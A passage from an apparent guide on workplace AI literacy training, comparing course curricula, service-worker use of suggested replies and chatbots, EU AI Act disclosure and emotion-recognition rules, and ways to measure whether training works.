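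Skills England has no AI product to sell, but the courses it checks against the benchmark come from industry. The UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* names Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce among the partners. *The Real Cost of the UK's 'Free AI Training for All'* (Carmi, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) found that all 14 foundation courses came from big US organisations that were promoting their own platforms. A vendor's course is useful to people who will use its tool, but the vendor has little reason to dwell on when they shouldn't use it. Carmi and colleagues also complain that nobody teaches workers their rights, how to negotiate over AI at work, or how to decide whether to use it at all.

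The AI Skills Hub also lists many courses that nobody has checked against the benchmark. Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, counted more than 590 courses, from 20-minute modules to master's degrees. About 60% charged a fee, although the government had advertised free training. Employers who send staff to the hub should therefore specify which course to take.

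The benchmarked courses run from under 20 minutes to nine hours (McCann, 2026, *UK Launches Free AI Training to Prepare 10 Million Workers*). A 20-minute course that covered all six skills would have little more than three minutes for each. Skills England tells employers that the badge for completing a benchmarked course shows a worker can use simple AI tools safely and responsibly, which is a lot to conclude from 20 minutes of training. Patel recalls that an earlier British government scheme counted some people as having completed a course after three minutes on the page.

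*Elements of AI* is a much longer and much older course. The University of Helsinki created it in 2018 with a Finnish company now called MinnaLearn, and it is free. Aschemann reports in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* that it takes 30 to 60 hours and has had more than two million registrations. To pass, learners must complete at least 90% of the exercises and get at least half right. The University of Helsinki's *Course Description* (2018) lists 16 learning objectives, including finding the best move in a simple game and explaining what a neural network is. A single objective covers bias, privacy, AI-generated content and work. The course overview on University of Helsinki and MinnaLearn's *Elements of AI* lists 25 exercises, of which only one is on the societal implications of AI, and a learner could skip it and still pass.

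The course is a good introduction to the science but would not prepare someone well for work at a hotel desk. Its lessons on probability are more useful than they look, since the arithmetic resembles that of the 60 drafts. But Velasco and colleagues match the course to their baseline tier, which seems far too ambitious. At 30 hours each, the hotel company's 300 people would spend 9,000 hours on it, compared with 620 hours for all three tiers in the earlier example. MinnaLearn seems to have reached the same conclusion about employers, because it also sells them a programme, Get AI Ready, that takes less than an hour.

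DigComp 3.0, the European Union's framework of digital skills for citizens, is a list of competences, not a course, so it has no set duration or test. Velasco and colleagues describe 21 competences in five areas. AI is part of all of them, and a label on each statement shows whether it concerns AI explicitly. The EU sells nothing with the framework. A course designer can use DigComp to check a course for gaps, but it has no separate ethics section to measure.

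The US Department of Labor issued the initial version of its framework in February 2026 and promised regular updates. The framework is voluntary guidance with five content areas: understanding AI, exploring its uses, directing it, evaluating its output and using it responsibly. Only the last is about ethics, unless evaluating output also counts. The responsible-use area is more detailed than the British benchmark and covers sensitive data, workplace rules, reporting misuse and staying accountable for the result. It lists plagiarism as misuse but doesn't cover when to tell a colleague that AI was used. None of the five areas mentions bias or unequal treatment, which is a serious gap for any employer that uses AI in hiring.

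The department also runs a free course, made with the education technology company Arist and based on the framework. Workers receive it by text message, ten minutes a day for seven days. GovCIO Media's *DOL's AI-Ready Initiative Gains Early Traction with Nationwide Rollout* mentions hands-on tasks and multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice questions can test whether someone knows that AI makes things up, but they are a poor test of whether that person would notice it in an email.

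The commercial courses reverse the balance. PwC, the audit and consulting firm, divides its *AI literacy* curriculum into 25 minutes on what AI is, 25 on risks and limitations, 25 on using generative AI, and 50 on the EU AI Act and AI safety. Risk and law therefore take up 75 of the 125 minutes. Knowing the structure of the Act will help a compliance officer more than a receptionist, who needs to know what to do with a guest's email.

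Some vendors mainly sell proof of training. appliedAI's *AI Literacy Training Compact* promises to make a team "AI Act-compliant in just 45 minutes" and supplies a certificate. Fast Lane lists the same course, with a quiz, at €34.99 a head for groups of 100 to 1,000, so the hotel company would pay €10,497 for its 300 staff. The course may be a decent baseline, but no generic course can make the company compliant by itself.

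| Curriculum | Who wrote it | Length | Assessment | Share on ethics and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skills England benchmark | UK government body; technology companies write the courses | Under 20 minutes to 9 hours | Badge on completion | 2 of 6 skills |
| *Elements of AI* | University of Helsinki and MinnaLearn | 30–60 hours | 90% of exercises done, half of them right | 1 of 25 exercises |
| DigComp 3.0 | European Union | None set | None | Spread across 21 competences |
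| US Department of Labor framework | US government | None set; its own course takes 70 minutes | Multiple-choice questions in the course | 1 of 5 areas, or 2 with checking |
| PwC's *AI literacy* | Audit and consulting firm | 2 hours 5 minutes | Professional-development points on completion | 75 of 125 minutes |

The shares are only roughly comparable, because some count exercises, some skills and some minutes. They still show that a buyer cannot judge a course by the words "AI literacy" in its title.

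Much of this material assumes that AI produces a draft and a person decides what to do with it. Salesforce's head in the UK and Ireland talks about training workers to manage AI agents that carry out tasks themselves, but Skills England's six skills cover only simple tools. An employee who supervises an agent that sends its own emails may have no draft to check. They have to decide beforehand which emails it may send without approval, and then check a sample of what it has sent.

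### A separate ethics module or ethics in every task

Course designers disagree about whether ethics should have its own module. Those who build it into tasks argue that people remember a rule better if they learn it where they will need it. A receptionist who learns prompting one week and checking the next could send unchecked drafts in between. *AI skills at work* (Slater, 2026) describes an employer that built its training around a new AI tool for complex regulatory submissions. Staff learnt to use the tool and validate its output while working on real projects.

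Another reason to build ethics into practical training is that people tend to come for the practical skills. *Prompt Engineering for Responsible Generative AI Use in African Education* (Quarshie, Willemse and colleagues, 2026) reports on three 90-minute webinars that taught ethics as part of writing prompts. On the registration form, 85% of the 468 participants said they were interested in AI for research and academic work, and 61% in ethical use. Many of them might have skipped ethics if the organisers had offered it as an optional extra.

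One argument for a separate module is that ethics built into other training is easily dropped. A trainer who is running late is likely to cut the discussion of data protection before the demonstration, and the timetable won't show the cut. A separate session appears in the training record, which an EU employer may have to produce. It also suits subjects that don't belong to any single task, such as unequal treatment, which is hard to detect while answering one email, and refusing a manager's request, which people don't learn by practising prompts.

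In practice the two approaches mix. Gomes insists on teaching legal governance from the first class, but one of that course's five four-hour classes is entirely about limitations, risks and ethics. The Department of Labor accepts either a standalone module or teaching inside existing courses. Neither Gomes nor Quarshie and colleagues compared the two arrangements, so the choice between them is based on argument for now.

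It is sensible to divide the training by subject. Staff choose tasks, check, protect data and write handover notes while answering emails, so they should practise these skills on emails. Fairness and refusal need separate time. The hotel company's three-hour course for receptionists and managers could spend 25 minutes on choosing tasks, 30 on writing requests with the booking terms attached, 50 on checking, 20 on data and 15 on handover notes, all using the hotel's own correspondence. The remaining 40 minutes would be split equally between the paired complaints and practising a refusal.

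The half-hour on writing requests is the only part that teaches purely tool skill, and it is the best part to shorten if the session overruns. Receptionists will learn from their own bad drafts how to ask for better ones, but they are much less likely to discover by themselves that the tool gives some guests worse answers than others.

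## Training for customer-facing and other service workers

The hotel company's three-hour course works only if its receptionists can leave the desk for that long. Courses like it are designed for people who have a computer, time set aside for training and some choice over which AI tool they use, but many people who serve guests, shoppers or patients have none of these.

### Why office courses fit service work badly

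Housekeepers and shop assistants spend little of the day at a desk, and a whole shift may share one tablet. If a course needs an individual login, they may end up taking it on their own phones after work. Some also read the course's language less well than they speak it. If a hotel company already translates its notices, slides in only one language would miss many of the people who depend on the translations.

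Staff also leave quickly. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) cites industry estimates that 60% of contact-centre agents leave each year. If a reception team of 20 lost people at that rate, as many as 12 of its members might never have taken an annual course by the time it came round again.

Customer-service agents may also have little time to check AI drafts. On Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, agents handle two or three chats at once and take 36 seconds on average to establish what a customer wants, according to *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The average chat lasts under eight minutes, so the two-minute check in the 60-draft example would take up about a quarter of it.

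Service workers usually don't choose or configure the AI tools they use. Lessons on picking suitable tasks and writing good prompts are of little use to a customer service agent whose employer has switched on suggested replies. That agent needs to know where the tool gets its information, what it lacks (such as last week's change to the returns policy) and whom to tell when it is wrong.

### An assistant that suggests replies

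The software company's assistant read each customer chat and suggested replies to the agent. It ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the supplier had trained further on the company's chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The company gave agents access at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare each agent's progress with that of colleagues who did not have the tool yet.

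Agents with access to the tool resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents resolved about 30% more, and agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience who did not. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more, though that could partly reflect the kind of agent who follows suggestions. The software outages offer better evidence. When the suggestions disappeared, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than before they got it, especially those who had followed it closely, so they had apparently learnt something from it. The best agents came to follow the suggestions more over time, even though this made their conversations slightly worse.

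Before getting access to the tool, agents at this company attended a three-hour online session in a small group, led by one of two employees of the AI supplier, both of whom had worked in contact centres. They received no further training on the tool. Because the session and the tool came together, it is impossible to tell how much of the 15% came from the session. The researchers also measured resolved issues and customer satisfaction, but not whether agents caught false suggestions.

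Alibaba's experiment has a stronger design, because the company randomly chose which agents got the tool. It involved 5,940 agents with less than a year in the job and lasted four weeks in early 2024. The assistant proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution, and the agent could send either with one click. Access cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. It had no detectable effect on how many customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Among the fifth of agents with the best ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and more customers came back.

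Customers were a little happier but no more likely to have their problem solved. A manager who judges the assistant only by ratings would miss that, and so would an agent who judges a suggestion by how pleasant it sounds. Ni and colleagues also found that agents sent suggestions unedited about three times as often as they edited them, and that unedited sending grew over the four weeks while editing stayed level. Some of those suggestions no doubt needed no editing, but we would expect the same pattern if agents stopped reading them.

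Agents who work with suggested replies most need the habit of checking for words that commit the company: an amount, a date, a rule or a promise. They can send a suggested apology unchanged. To practise this, a trainer can give agents twelve printed suggestions and a one-page policy sheet, with fifteen seconds to decide whether to send, fix or drop each suggestion. The strongest agents should be told explicitly that they may ignore the tool, and nobody should set them a target for using it.

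Pay incentives can undo the effects of training. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses for targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of an agent's take-home pay. An agent who stops to check a refund rule therefore loses money, and no course will outweigh that for long. The employer has to exclude checking time from the targets or reward agents for reporting errors.

### Telling customers they are dealing with an AI

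Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "obvious" narrowly. A customer-service chatbot on a website needs a notice. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is stating that "Services on this website use AI" or calling the chatbot an "assistant". Where the bot handles complaints, customers will probably need reminders during the conversation.

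If the hotel buys a chatbot and uses it as supplied, this duty falls on the vendor. The hotel becomes a provider if it has a chatbot built, or modifies someone else's, and runs it under its own name. The receptionist who writes the bot's greeting should know this, because "Hi, I'm Sophie from reception!" beside a photograph of a smiling woman could mislead guests.

Emails that a receptionist drafts with AI are usually outside the disclosure rule, because the guest is dealing with a person who uses a tool. Where a service mixes human and AI replies, the European Commission says the company need not disclose the AI's part if people have "properly reviewed and sent" the messages and are the customer's main contact. It is not enough that a human could step in. An employee who sends forty messages an hour without reading them is hardly reviewing them, so the company's legal position depends partly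 on whether training and workload lead employees to read drafts before sending them. An AI agent that writes and sends its own emails must identify itself as AI and name the person on whose behalf it acts.

Staff also need an honest answer to the question "Am I talking to a bot?", because people now ask humans this too. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examines text conversations between clients and crisis counsellors. Clients suspected AI in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6% in March 2025. Suspicion was more common when questions went unanswered, replies were repetitive or impersonal, or waits were long. Most counsellors assured the client that they were human, and 55% of the clients who heard this became less suspicious. Hotel guests are seldom in that kind of distress, but pasted replies look much the same to them. A receptionist can say, "I'm a person. I use a tool to help me write,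 and I've read your message myself." They should claim to have read the message only if they have.

### A chatbot that hands over after a mistake

Suppose the hotel's website chatbot tells a guest directly that anyone who cancels 24 hours ahead gets a full refund. The guest cancels, is charged anyway and asks to speak to a person. The receptionist who takes over the conversation did not make the mistake and may not know about it.

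A guest who believes a hotel's own chatbot is behaving as most people do, though receptionists are sometimes tempted to think the guest should have checked. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) draws on 18 earlier studies to examine AI that people reasonably take to speak for an organisation, such as a service chatbot. Few of those studies took place in real services. General warnings that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. For example, medical students who saw the standard warning under ChatGPT followed its diagnostic advice about as much as those who did not. A Canadian tribunal has held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot.

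Training should first teach workers to read the customer's conversation with the chatbot before replying. This is easy on Taobao, where the customer moves from chatbot to agent within the same chat window. If the hotel's system shows the receptionist only "Guest has billing query", training cannot make up for the missing conversation, and someone should fix the system. After reading the conversation, the receptionist should give their name and say they are a person, since the guest may not have noticed the handover.

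Next they correct the false statement in plain words, such as "The chat told you that you would get a full refund. That was wrong, and I'm sorry." A vague reply like "Our terms are a little different" leaves the guest unsure whether the refund is coming. Blaming the bot doesn't help, because the guest takes its answers as the hotel's.

Most receptionists have no authority to decide whether to pay the refund anyway, so they should neither promise it nor refuse it. They need to know who can decide during their shift and how soon. A small hotel might let receptionists honour any chatbot promise up to, say, €150. Receptionists should also save the conversation and report the error to whoever maintains the chatbot, because it may give the next guest the same answer.

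### AI notes and translation

A care worker who used to write up a visit by hand may now speak into a phone, or let it record the visit, and receive a finished note. Training has to explain that a transcription tool is meant to keep every word, while a summary leaves things out. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that other software can detect it, and the European Commission exempts transcriptions and translations from this requirement but not summaries. People may not be able to see the mark, so the next care worker could still mistake an AI summary for a colleague's own words.

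If a client says that he skipped his evening tablet because it made him dizzy, the transcription tool's summary might read, "Client reports dizziness. Evening medication discussed." Both sentences are accurate, but the next worker will not learn that he missed a dose. Care staff should check the note before they leave, while they still remember the visit and the client can correct it. They should check what it says about medicines, food and drink, falls, and anything the client refused, and read those parts aloud to the client. Article 50 does not require a notice for a transcription tool, but data-protection law has its own rules on informing people, and clients have an obvious interest in knowing if their conversations in the bathroom are recorded.

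In hotels and restaurants, the more common tool is a translation app on a phone. It is fine for directions to the station, and staff get better results with short sentences and no idioms. Allergies, medicines, anything the guest has to sign and the kitchen's safety notices need a bilingual colleague. If none is available, staff can show the guest something to inspect, such as the ingredients label. Translating the app's output back with the same app is a weak check, because the app may repeat its mistake in reverse and produce a sentence that looks correct. It is better to ask the guest to say in their own words what they cannot eat.

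### AI that monitors or scores staff

Contact-centre software can also rate the workers who use it, for example on speed, wording or tone of voice. Since 2 February 2025, the EU has banned employers from using AI to infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, such as their face, voice or typing patterns. Legislators doubted the science and were concerned about employers' power over employees. Medical and safety uses are exempt, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the exemption is narrow and does not cover general monitoring for stress or burnout.

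The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give examples, several of them from service work.

| What the employer does with AI | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| Tracks call-centre agents' anger by webcam or voice | Banned |
| Uses supermarket cameras to judge whether staff are happy | Banned |
| Infers a job applicant's emotions during recruitment | Banned |
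| Analyses an agent's emotions only for that agent's own training | Allowed if HR never sees the results and they cannot affect the person's job |
| Detects anger in customers' voices to help agents cope | Not banned |
| Counts smiles without drawing conclusions about mood | Not emotion recognition |
| Infers emotions from written text alone | Outside the ban |

The training exception matters to anyone buying a course. Role-play software that rates a trainee's voice for warmth may be lawful as private practice, but it is unlawful if the score goes to HR or decides who passes probation. The last row also has an odd consequence for contact centres that handle both calls and chats. An employer may apparently use AI to judge an agent's mood from typed messages but not from their voice.

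Article 50 separately requires employers that analyse emotions in customers' voices to tell the customers. This duty falls on the deployer, so the hotel cannot leave it to the vendor. Software that detects a guest's anger on a phone call can also detect the receptionist's. The Commission says only that employers must make sure they are not tracking staff and have sufficient safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that it is unclear whether the ban covers tools that can detect emotions but are mainly meant for something else, such as transcribing meetings. In the Budapest Bank case of 2022, before the ban existed, the Hungarian data-protection authority found that using AI to analyse employees' and customers' emotions broke data-protection law, and it ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings.

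Staff need to learn which system records them, what it scores, who sees the score, whether it affects their pay or shifts, and how to dispute it. A good exercise is to have agents mark where the score on one of their own calls is wrong. If the software scored forty seconds of silence as poor service when the agent was checking a refund rule, the supervisor should correct the score in front of the group. Managers need a separate lesson on asking the vendor in writing, before they switch on any new feature, whether it infers emotions from voices or faces. An agent who suspects that a feature does this can use the contact outside the line of command.

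### Programmes for service workers

Some of the best-known initiatives set rules for using AI rather than offer courses. The University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has led work on generative AI in English adult social care, with care providers, care workers and people who receive care. The work produced a joint statement in 2024 and guidance in 2025. Its central idea is that AI should support the values of care, such as dignity, independence and control over one's own life. A trainer could base the exercise about the missed tablet on that idea, by asking whether the client would recognise the note as an account of his evening.

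The Culinary Union, which represents hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas, won contracts from the large casino companies in 2023. They require employers to give notice of new technology that would affect jobs and to train workers for the jobs it creates. They also protect staff from tracking technology. A union can bargain over things that training cannot change, such as whether a hotel uses a score to discipline people. In retail, Walmart announced in 2025 that it would offer its American staff free AI certificates from OpenAI, which again raises the problem of vendors teaching the use of their own products.

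Neither the Oxford guidance on good practice, nor the rights created by the Las Vegas contracts, nor a certificate shows whether staff behave differently afterwards. Larger experiments may not settle this either. In *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, an experiment still under way, Bloom and Moore (2026) are studying thousands of sales and support staff at a technology firm that randomly assigned AI tools, including assistants that listen to live calls. They plan to measure learning, satisfaction and staff turnover. But the firm randomised the tools and not the training, so the results will provide little evidence on how to teach people to use them well.

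### A ten-minute briefing on the refund email

Most service teams already meet for a few minutes at the change of shift, and an employer can use that time for training. The example below is for six receptionists and needs no screens. Each pair gets one sheet with the guest's email (without the name), the AI's draft reply and the hotel's cancellation terms, which are invented. Guests can cancel free of charge until seven days before arrival. After that, the hotel keeps the price of the first night unless the duty manager waives it.

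| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | The supervisor reads out the guest's email: cancelling two days before arrival, ill, asking about a refund |
| 1–3 | Pairs underline every word in the draft that commits the hotel, then compare those words with the terms |
| 3–5 | Each pair rewrites the wrong sentence and one pair reads theirs out |
| 5–8 | One person plays a guest who has already received the wrong email; another answers aloud |
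| 8–9 | The supervisor names who decides on refunds this shift and where to send bad drafts |
| 9–10 | Everyone names one rule guests often ask about and says where the correct version is |

The pairs should underline "24 hours" and "full refund". A good replacement would be: "As you are cancelling within seven days of arrival, our terms allow us to keep the price of the first night, but I have asked the duty manager whether we can waive it and will write to you by six this evening." This is less pleasant to read than the AI's version, but the hotel can keep to it. In the role play, the supervisor listens for an admission that the email came from the hotel, an apology, and a time by which the guest will have an answer. People who read slowly can do the whole exercise by listening to their partner, and a bilingual colleague can check a translated sheet.

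The briefing deals with one kind of error because studies of warnings suggest that it helps to be specific. Blanchard and colleagues think telling people where an AI system tends to fail is more promising than reminding them that it can fail. The evidence for this is limited and none of it comes from shift briefings, so the hotel would be making a reasonable guess.

A ten-minute briefing for all 90 reception and booking staff takes only 15 hours of staff time in total, and the three-hour course would take as much time as 18 such briefings. With six subjects in weekly rotation, a new receptionist would cover all of them within six weeks, unless they were off on a briefing day. The supervisor should change the planted error each time the refund briefing comes round. Otherwise staff will learn to look for "24 hours" and miss a different error, such as a promise of free parking.

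## How to measure whether training worked

After three months of shift briefings, the hotel company will have a spreadsheet listing 90 reception and booking staff and the dates they attended. It is worth keeping as the company's Article 4 record, but it doesn't show whether receptionists now notice an invented refund rule. To find that out, the company has to test staff or examine their work.

### Four levels of evidence

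Evaluators usually sort evidence about workplace training into four levels, a scheme that goes back to the American professor Donald Kirkpatrick in the 1950s.

| Level | Evidence at the hotel | What it can show | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A feedback form after the briefing | Whether staff found the session clear and relevant | People can enjoy a session and learn nothing |
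| Knowledge | A quiz, or ten drafts to sort into good and bad | Whether staff can find an error when asked to look | Nobody is queuing at the desk during a quiz |
| Behaviour on the job | Checks on emails that staff have sent | Whether staff check drafts in ordinary work | Behaviour may have changed for other reasons |
| Results | Wrongly promised refunds, complaints, minutes per email | Whether the hotel and its guests are better off | Season, prices and staffing change too |

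Completion records don't measure any of these levels. A receptionist who daydreamed through the briefing has the same entry as one who found the error first, so a completion rate of 98% mostly shows that the sessions were well scheduled.

Results matter most to the company but are the hardest to interpret. Suppose staff report four AI errors a month before the briefings and nine a month afterwards. The drafts may have got worse, or receptionists may have followed the briefings and started reporting errors they used to hide. To tell which, someone has to check a random sample of sent emails in the same way before and after the briefings.

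### Ratings people give themselves

The easiest way to measure AI literacy is to ask people to rate their own by marking how much they agree with statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks". *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 published scales, of which 13 relied on self-rating and three used questions with right answers.

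The questions within each scale mostly fitted together well statistically. But few developers had checked whether their scale covered the right content, gave a stable result or registered a change after teaching. None had examined measurement error, which is how far a score moves when nothing about the person has changed. Without knowing this, an employer cannot tell whether a two-point rise after a course reflects learning or measurement error. No one had tested whether a translated scale measures the same thing as the original, which matters to a hotel whose kitchen staff would need it in several languages.

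Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, updated this picture to August 2026 and found several new tests with right answers. Verí also pooled three studies in which people both rated themselves and took a test. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was 0.055, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always rise together. The exact figure is uncertain because all three studies came from a single research programme and one carried 77% of the weight.

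Other studies also found a weak link between self-ratings and test scores. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave 288 Taiwanese teachers and trainee teachers self-rating and test questions on the same four areas, and the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. *Perceived and demonstrated generative AI literacy in engineering problem solving* (Liu, Zhang and Pan, 2026) found a correlation of 0.265 among 1,206 Chinese engineering students. Even at that value, self-ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in test scores. An employer that lets confident staff skip the course is therefore likely to excuse many people who need it.

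Self-ratings are still a reasonable measure of confidence. Zhang and colleagues identified groups who overestimated or underestimated themselves, and a trainer would want to treat these groups differently. But a good course may lower the ratings of people who discover how much they had missed, so lower ratings after training don't necessarily mean the course failed.

### Tests with right answers

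The new knowledge tests are short enough for a workplace. One has 12 questions and comes with typical scores from 2,131 German-speaking adults, half of whom got eight or fewer right. Another has 20 questions on generative AI, and its scores predicted university students' performance on AI-assisted tasks better than the students' own ratings did. Verí warns that no one has justified a workplace pass mark for either test. Cheating is also easy, since anyone taking a test online can paste the questions into a chatbot. Liu, Zhang and Pan told their students to work without AI but could not check whether they did.

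A bigger doubt is whether general questions measure what a job requires. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, taught two groups of 13 trainees in a US Navy robotics programme how to use AI systems. The first group took an established test designed for university students. One question assumed that people prove mathematical theorems better than AI, which was already out of date. For the second group, the researchers dropped 17 questions as obscure, outdated or off topic and wrote 13 new ones. Both groups improved clearly on short quizzes about each module, but neither improved significantly on its general test.

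The researchers then tried multiple-choice questions about decisions in a naval setting. In one, an AI model predicts landing-gear failures, but many of the engineers' reports used to judge it contain only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". The trainee has to work out how this affects the model. Scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.70 with trainees' written explanations of their choices, against 0.24 for the revised general test, and 0.61 with their success at training an image-recognition model, against 0.43. The general test correlated more strongly with performance on a third task, collecting suitable photographs.

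These correlations come from ten people, so they are a reason to try scenarios but don't prove that scenarios work. With 13 trainees per group, the study may also have been too small to detect a moderate gain on the general tests. Bogart and colleagues asked the scenario questions only once, after the training, so nobody knows whether scores on them improved.

For most employers, the best test is still a sample of the job. Liu, Zhang and Pan gave their students plausible but flawed AI answers to engineering problems. One answer recommended an aluminium alloy for a welded bracket on the coast, considering only the alloy's strength. Students could earn two points for naming the central error, two for saying what evidence would settle it, one for considering constraints or risks, and one for a workable correction. Two markers scored the responses separately and agreed closely.

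A hotel could use the same scheme for the refund email. A receptionist would earn two points for spotting the 24-hour rule, two for checking the booking terms, one for noticing that the guest is ill and may qualify for a waiver, and one for writing a usable replacement sentence. Vendors prefer multiple choice because marking these answers takes a few minutes per person.

Skill in supervising AI agents that act by themselves is harder to test. Verí found no validated test of this skill, which includes limiting an agent's access to what the task needs and checking that work it marks as finished is done.

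### What usage logs can add

Logs from an approved AI tool cover every user on ordinary days and take no extra staff time, whereas tests measure what people can do when they know they are being watched. The logs can show how often each team uses the tool, how many drafts go out unedited and how long each draft was open before it was sent. Most people take about half a minute to read 120 words, so a draft of that length sent after three seconds almost certainly went unread.

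Logs don't show whether a draft was right. Staff may have left a draft unedited because it was already correct, or changed the greeting and left in a false refund rule. Logs also don't record use of a chatbot on the receptionist's own phone. If use of the approved tool doubles after a course, staff may be using AI more, or they may have moved from their phones to the hotel's system, which would be a different kind of success.

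Logs are most useful for drawing a sample. Someone who knows the booking terms can take 50 sent emails a month at random, check each promise in them, and record the share of promises that were wrong. Staff should know that the company does this, because reading individual logs without telling them would raise data-protection problems and lead them to go back to their phones.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

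None of these methods yet separates sensible trust in AI from blind trust. Counting how often people follow the AI doesn't help, because following it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solved this by having each person answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then keep or change their answer. The researchers know the correct answer to every question and deliberately include some wrong advice.

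This procedure yields two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer, as a share of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person kept their own answer, as a share of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. A perfect user would score 100% on both. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

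Suppose the hotel company's reception staff answer 200 questions about whether a guest can have a refund. The staff get 130 right before seeing the AI's advice, and the AI gets 140 right. Both are right on 90 questions and both are wrong on 20, so they disagree on the other 90. The table compares two invented courses, assuming that staff never change an answer the AI agrees with.

| | Cases | Before training | After course A | After course B |
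|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right: person switched | 50 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) | 30 (60%) |
| Person right, AI wrong: person held firm | 40 | 24 (60%) | 34 (85%) | 34 (85%) |
| Final answers correct | 200 | 144 (72%) | 144 (72%) | 154 (77%) |

Course A taught people to distrust the AI. They now reject its bad advice far more often, but they also reject more of its good advice, so their overall accuracy hasn't changed. Measuring only how often they reject bad advice would make the course look highly successful, while measuring only final accuracy would hide both changes. Course B taught people to tell good advice from bad.

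The same problem occurs in real data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations to AI advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overruled wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). Employers should therefore ask for separate figures on how often people accept correct advice and how often they overrule wrong advice.

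The measures leave out cases where the employee and the AI are both wrong at the start. If a hotel receptionist doesn't know the cancellation rule and the AI invents one, the case isn't counted, which may be what happened with the refund email. A company should therefore also record the share of wrong drafts that got through, whatever the receptionist believed beforehand. Asking people for their own answer first may also make them think harder than they would at work, which could inflate the scores.

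There is no standard for a good score either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, only ten of which used these measures. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or crowd workers rather than people doing their own job. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, people with AI should do better than either would alone. The hotel's staff already meet this minimum before training, with 72% correct when they use the AI, compared with 65% on their own and 70% for the AI alone.

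### A trial that a company could run

A randomised experiment, unlike a before-and-after test, can separate the effect of a course from other changes during the same period, such as an update to the AI tool. An employer with enough staff can run such an experiment without outside researchers.

The company should randomise teams rather than individuals, because untrained staff would pick up part of the course from trained colleagues. It can pair teams of similar size and workload, toss a coin to decide which team in each pair trains first, and train the other three months later. In the EU, both groups should have the baseline session at the start, because Article 4 also applies to the comparison group. The trial then measures what the fuller course adds.

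The next step is to plant errors. The exercise with ten drafts would do as a classroom test, but such tests need a far higher error rate than real work has. Schemmer and colleagues showed participants wrong advice in half the cases, although their AI was right 86% of the time. If 3% of a hotel's drafts contain a serious error, a test with the same error rate would need about 167 drafts to include five serious errors, which is too many to ask a receptionist to check.

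The hotel can avoid this problem by using a form of mystery shopping. It can send emails from invented guests to the ordinary inbox and arrange for the tool's drafts to contain a known error, so no real guest can receive a false promise. A receptionist who handles 60 drafts a day sees about 3,600 in three months, so five planted ones will hardly change the job. The company should tell everyone beforehand that some emails will be tests, consult staff representatives, and promise that individual results will not affect pay or discipline.

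Everyone should take the test before training and again three months after it. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, re-analysed five experiments and showed why the first test matters. In one, on trip planning, people facing complex tasks seemed to cope worse with wrong AI advice, but much of the gap existed before they saw any advice. The paper also recommends scoring how people respond to correct advice, as the exercise with ten drafts does. A test on the day of the course mainly measures memory, while one three months later shows whether the habit has lasted, which is what training transfer means. The errors should be new each time, and whoever marks the replies should not know which teams had the course.

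The company should also write down its main measure beforehand, such as the share of planted errors that staff miss. A firm that compares 20 unrelated figures afterwards has about a 40% chance that at least one will look like a significant improvement by luck.

If people drop out before the final test, training can appear to work when it doesn't. In a hypothetical study with 100 people in each group, 80 people in the trained group take the test and 16 of them miss the error, a rate of 20%. In the comparison group, 90 take it and 27 miss it, a rate of 30%. If everyone who was absent would have missed the error, the rates become 36% and 37%, and the benefit almost disappears. That assumes the worst about the absentees, but the company should report how many people started in each group, how many took the test and how the results change under assumptions like this one. It should also count people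 in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they skipped the course.

### How many people it takes

Suppose 30% of untrained staff miss a planted error and the company hopes to cut this to 20%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a fall and accepts the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each group is:

7.85 × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 290

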